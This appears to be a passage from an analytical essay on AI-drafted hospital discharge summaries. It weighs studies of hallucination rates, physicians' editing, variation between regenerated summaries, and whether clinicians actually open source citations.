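Human review improves documents in some settings. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, randomised eye doctors at Kyoto University Hospital to write documents alone or to edit drafts by Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. Seventeen doctors each completed a discharge summary and a referral letter for six simulated patients. Specialists graded these documents and the unedited drafts without knowing how each had been written. The edited documents scored higher than those doctors wrote alone in most areas of quality, and the unedited drafts scored lowest.

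Editing a drafted summary took about a minute less than writing one, but editing a drafted referral took almost a minute more. Either difference could be due to chance. Referrals were short, and doctors could write one in under three minutes, so reading and correcting a draft may be no quicker than writing from scratch. The hospital's eye department had helped to develop the product, and two of the five graders had written the simulated cases.

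In a South Korean study, physicians' edits made AI-drafted discharge notes slightly less complete. Song, Park and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, had six emergency physicians at a large hospital produce notes with and without an AI assistant. According to JUCM, the unedited AI drafts scored 4.34 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 4.23 for the edited versions and 4.03 for notes written without AI. The edited notes also scored higher for correctness than those written without AI, at 4.38 against 4.20.

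The Korean physicians may have cut details they considered trivial, and the loss was small. Kyoto's drafts were weaker and probably left doctors more to fix. Still, the result is a reason for caution with personal histories, because a busy editor shortening a text can delete "she denied it" as easily as a model can.

### Summaries in a seven-hospital system

Review is harder when a summary contains many errors and no single reader knows the whole record. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sells a tool that summarises inpatients' notes. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an August 2026 study of the tool's use in a seven-hospital system. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues collected 706 summaries from 445 hospital encounters.

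The researchers developed an automatic hallucination detector on 30 summaries and compared its results with physicians' verdicts on another five. The detector then checked the remaining 671 summaries, which contained 40,452 atomic claims, and flagged 11.79% of the claims (about 4,770) as hallucinations. The average summary had about 60 claims, of which about seven were flagged.

Yesil Science calls the flagged claims fabricated, which goes further than the evidence because software flagged them. In the five test summaries, the detector agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 claims, so they disagreed on nine. If the same 3% disagreement held across the whole study, the true error rate would be between about 8.7%, or five claims per summary, if every disagreement was a false alarm, and about 14.8%, or nine per summary, if every one was a missed error. Five summaries are limited evidence for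 either figure, and most of the flags that Duke's researchers checked by hand were wrong.

Even five unsupported claims per summary would be a lot for a reader to find. In the paediatric trial, doctors dealt with fewer than one error of the two listed types per draft.

The tool drew on an average of only 5.8% of a patient's notes. Such a low percentage can be reasonable, although Yesil Science calls it cherry-picking, because inpatient records contain many routine and copied entries and a doctor taking over a patient mostly needs the recent ones. The tool is more likely to miss facts that appear only once. If it chose notes at random, a single note about a bereavement would have about a 6% chance of selection, while a remark that staff had copied into seven notes would have a 34% chance of appearing at least once. Real software doesn't choose at random, so these figures only illustrate how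 repetition can make a claim more likely to be selected.

The summaries also changed from one run to the next. When the researchers compared 385 pairs of regenerated summaries, 32.7% had identical text and 37.9% had the same meaning, so about 259 pairs differed in wording and only about 20 of those kept the same meaning. Two summaries can differ without either being wrong, for example if each includes a different true detail. But a doctor who has checked one version has not checked the version a colleague generates later. A hospital could avoid this by saving the checked summary and showing it to the next reader.

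In a survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification. Yesil Science reads the 45.9% as evidence of distrust, but it could equally be cause for alarm, since the tool may make several unsupported claims per summary. However, the survey recorded attitudes, and clinicians who feel comfortable with little verification may still check the summaries.

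### Errors that doctors report

A pilot at Stanford found far fewer hallucinations, but it relied on physicians to notice them. From August to October 2025, a tool called MedAgentBrief summarised patients' hospital stays overnight, and the 11 physicians on a general medicine unit received the drafts by email each morning. The tool used Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft each summary, refine it and check it for hallucinations. It also linked each statement to its source note, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). Physicians could use, edit or ignore the drafts, and they used AI text in 57% of 384 discharges.

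Physicians gave detailed feedback on 100 summaries. Of these, 25 had omissions, 20 had inaccuracies and 2 had hallucinations. The physicians judged that 88 had no potential to cause harm if left unedited. The tool could not have included many of the omitted details, because they were events that happened after it drafted the summary overnight or test results stored outside the notes.

The 2% is a share of summaries and depends on what busy doctors noticed, so it can't be compared with the Epic study's seven flagged claims per summary. The tools and patients differed too. The systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* found this problem throughout the research, where studies measured safety and workload against incompatible denominators.

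Doctors also commented mostly on drafts they used: 88 of the 219 they used and 12 of the 165 they did not. If they rejected the worst drafts without comment, the true share of drafts with errors would be higher than the feedback indicates.

Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes the most serious case in the pilot, a summary that one physician rated as likely to cause moderate harm. The summary correctly reported that the patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but it left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course and that the oral drugs were a preventive measure for an unrelated condition. A reader could easily conclude that the infection still needed treatment. A citation would not have exposed the problem, because the notes supported everything the summary said about the switch. Independent reviewers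 later decided that the summary posed no risk.

Physicians believed the tool saved them more than ten minutes per summary. Computer logs showed savings of three minutes at most, which could be due to chance. Before the pilot, the median time logged on a summary was 10.7 minutes, so saving more than ten would have meant spending almost no time on it. Stanford's researchers think checking a draft feels like less effort than writing one.

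The logs may also have missed part of the benefit. They recorded the time physicians spent in the discharge summary, but much of the work is reading other notes beforehand. If the tool saved reading time, the physicians' estimates would be closer to the truth, but they would also have seen less of the record they needed to judge the draft. The published figures do not show whether the tool saved reading time.

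Physicians' burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a 0-to-4 scale. The benefit is plausible, but the pilot had no comparison group, so other changes on the unit could have contributed. One of the researchers, April Liang, found the drafts most useful for complicated patients she had met shortly before discharge. In one case, a draft drew her attention to anaemia that was not central to the patient's stay but that the family doctor needed to know about.

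Doctors are also least able to check those patients' summaries from memory, so they are least likely to notice errors in the cases where a good summary would help them most.

### The summaries that AI would replace

It is fairer to compare AI summaries with those written by tired doctors, which have their own faults, than with a perfect document. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a comparison of 649 summaries by clinicians with 645 by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for patients at five London hospital sites. Physicians assessed the summaries against the full records and would be 22.2 percentage points more likely to sign the AI versions with minor edits or none.

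| Share of summaries scoring 3 or more for potential harm | AI | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or incorrect clinical information | 26.2% | 45.1% |
| Requested actions and plans after discharge | 26.8% | 51.5% |

Based on these figures, a hospital that adopted the AI summaries might reduce harm even if its doctors checked them no better than they check one another's work. This is a serious argument for using such tools, and people who demand perfect accuracy tend to overlook it.

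How far the London result applies depends on the human summaries used for comparison. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, blinded reviewers at a Dutch hospital gave AI and physician summaries the same median total score, 14 out of 15. The physicians' summaries were more complete, and the AI summaries were more concise. The London doctors may have written poorer summaries than the Dutch doctors, or the reviewers in the two studies may have applied different standards.

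The London study was also a retrospective review, despite the word "trial" in Yesil's title. The admissions dated from September 2022 to September 2023, and no ward relied on the AI summaries. Reviewers compared each text with the record, so the results measure the quality of the drafts, not whether a doctor at the end of a shift would have found their errors. Half the patients stayed for three days or less. A three-day admission leaves a compact record written by one team, which is much easier to summarise than twenty years of contact with different services.

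### Whether readers open the citations

Scout and MedAgentBrief both link claims to sources, but neither project has published how often clinicians followed the links. The times in the Duke trial suggest that participants couldn't have checked every claim. The five Scout outputs the researchers examined by hand averaged about 37 claims each. A participant who verified 37 claims in six minutes, the average time, would have had less than ten seconds for each, even with no time spent writing the request, waiting for Scout or reading its answer. At ten seconds per claim, checking an Epic summary of average length would take ten minutes.

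Most people presumably check a few claims and trust the rest. This can work well if they check the right ones, such as a surprising diagnosis or a dose that looks too high. But they are least likely to check plausible claims, and the abbreviations in the paediatric trial suggest that errors in such claims go unnoticed. A summary could help by marking the claims that most need checking, such as those based on a single old entry or a relative's account.

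At Stanford, no physician reported a citation error. This may be because the citations were accurate, which is plausible for a model that had been through three rounds of drafting and checking, or because physicians seldom opened them. The published *Anonymized sample of a MedAgentBrief-generated summary* has a control labelled "Show Citations", which suggests that readers had to choose to display them.

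That sample also contains a statement that readers should want a source for. Its first sentence describes a man as having a substance use disorder and being "intermittently compliant with therapy". The quoted phrase is a judgement about his behaviour over time, which might be based on several missed appointments or on one doctor's irritated remark. A reader can't tell which without opening the notes.

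Source links are compatible with faster work. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes summaries for heart failure patients in which key details link to the original documents. In a small pilot, physicians who relied on the summaries often reviewed charts more quickly and no less accurately. As at Duke, this is evidence that the summaries were useful, but it does not show whether the links contributed.

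Citations could raise readers' trust in a summary without leading them to check it more. They make a text look well researched, and a reader may take them as proof that somebody has verified the content. No trial of summaries of patients' records appears to have tested this. Researchers could give groups of clinicians the same summary with no citations, with correct ones, or with some that link to passages that do not support the claims. They could then record how much each group trusted the summary, which links they opened and how many planted errors they found. If the group with misleading citations trusted the summary as much as the group with correct ones, the citations would mainly be making the summary look reliable rather than helping clinicians check it.

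The design of the link probably matters too. Scout's evidence cards show the original words, so someone who opened the card for a claim about PTSD would see the question mark at once. The cards probably make this easier to notice than a link to a whole file would, but the Duke trial had no group with a different kind of citation.

Hospitals can't rely on user feedback to learn how well checking works in practice. During Scout's three-month pilot, users rated only 277 of 6,641 interactions (4.2%), giving 173 a 4 or 5 out of 5 and 60 a 1 or 2. Gao and colleagues caution that so small a share may not be representative, and that people often used low ratings to report faults. Yuksel found that feedback on the European hospital's assistant dropped once the tool moved from a one-month pilot into routine use. The asylum tool's inbox for errors was also nearly empty. Software could instead log each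 time a user opens a citation, which would at least show whether checking declines as a tool becomes familiar.

Scout's pilot users did ask for the kind of summary in which this matters. Psychiatry had more users than any other specialty, 31 out of 213, and 54% of all questions were requests for broad summaries or chart review. In the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Care Practitioner Feedback*, a clinical social worker in child and family mental health praises Scout for summarising a patient's mental health history in seconds, "instead of combing through hundreds of notes". If she had read the notes herself, she would have come across denials and question marks. With a summary, she sees them only if the model has kept them or if she opens the source.
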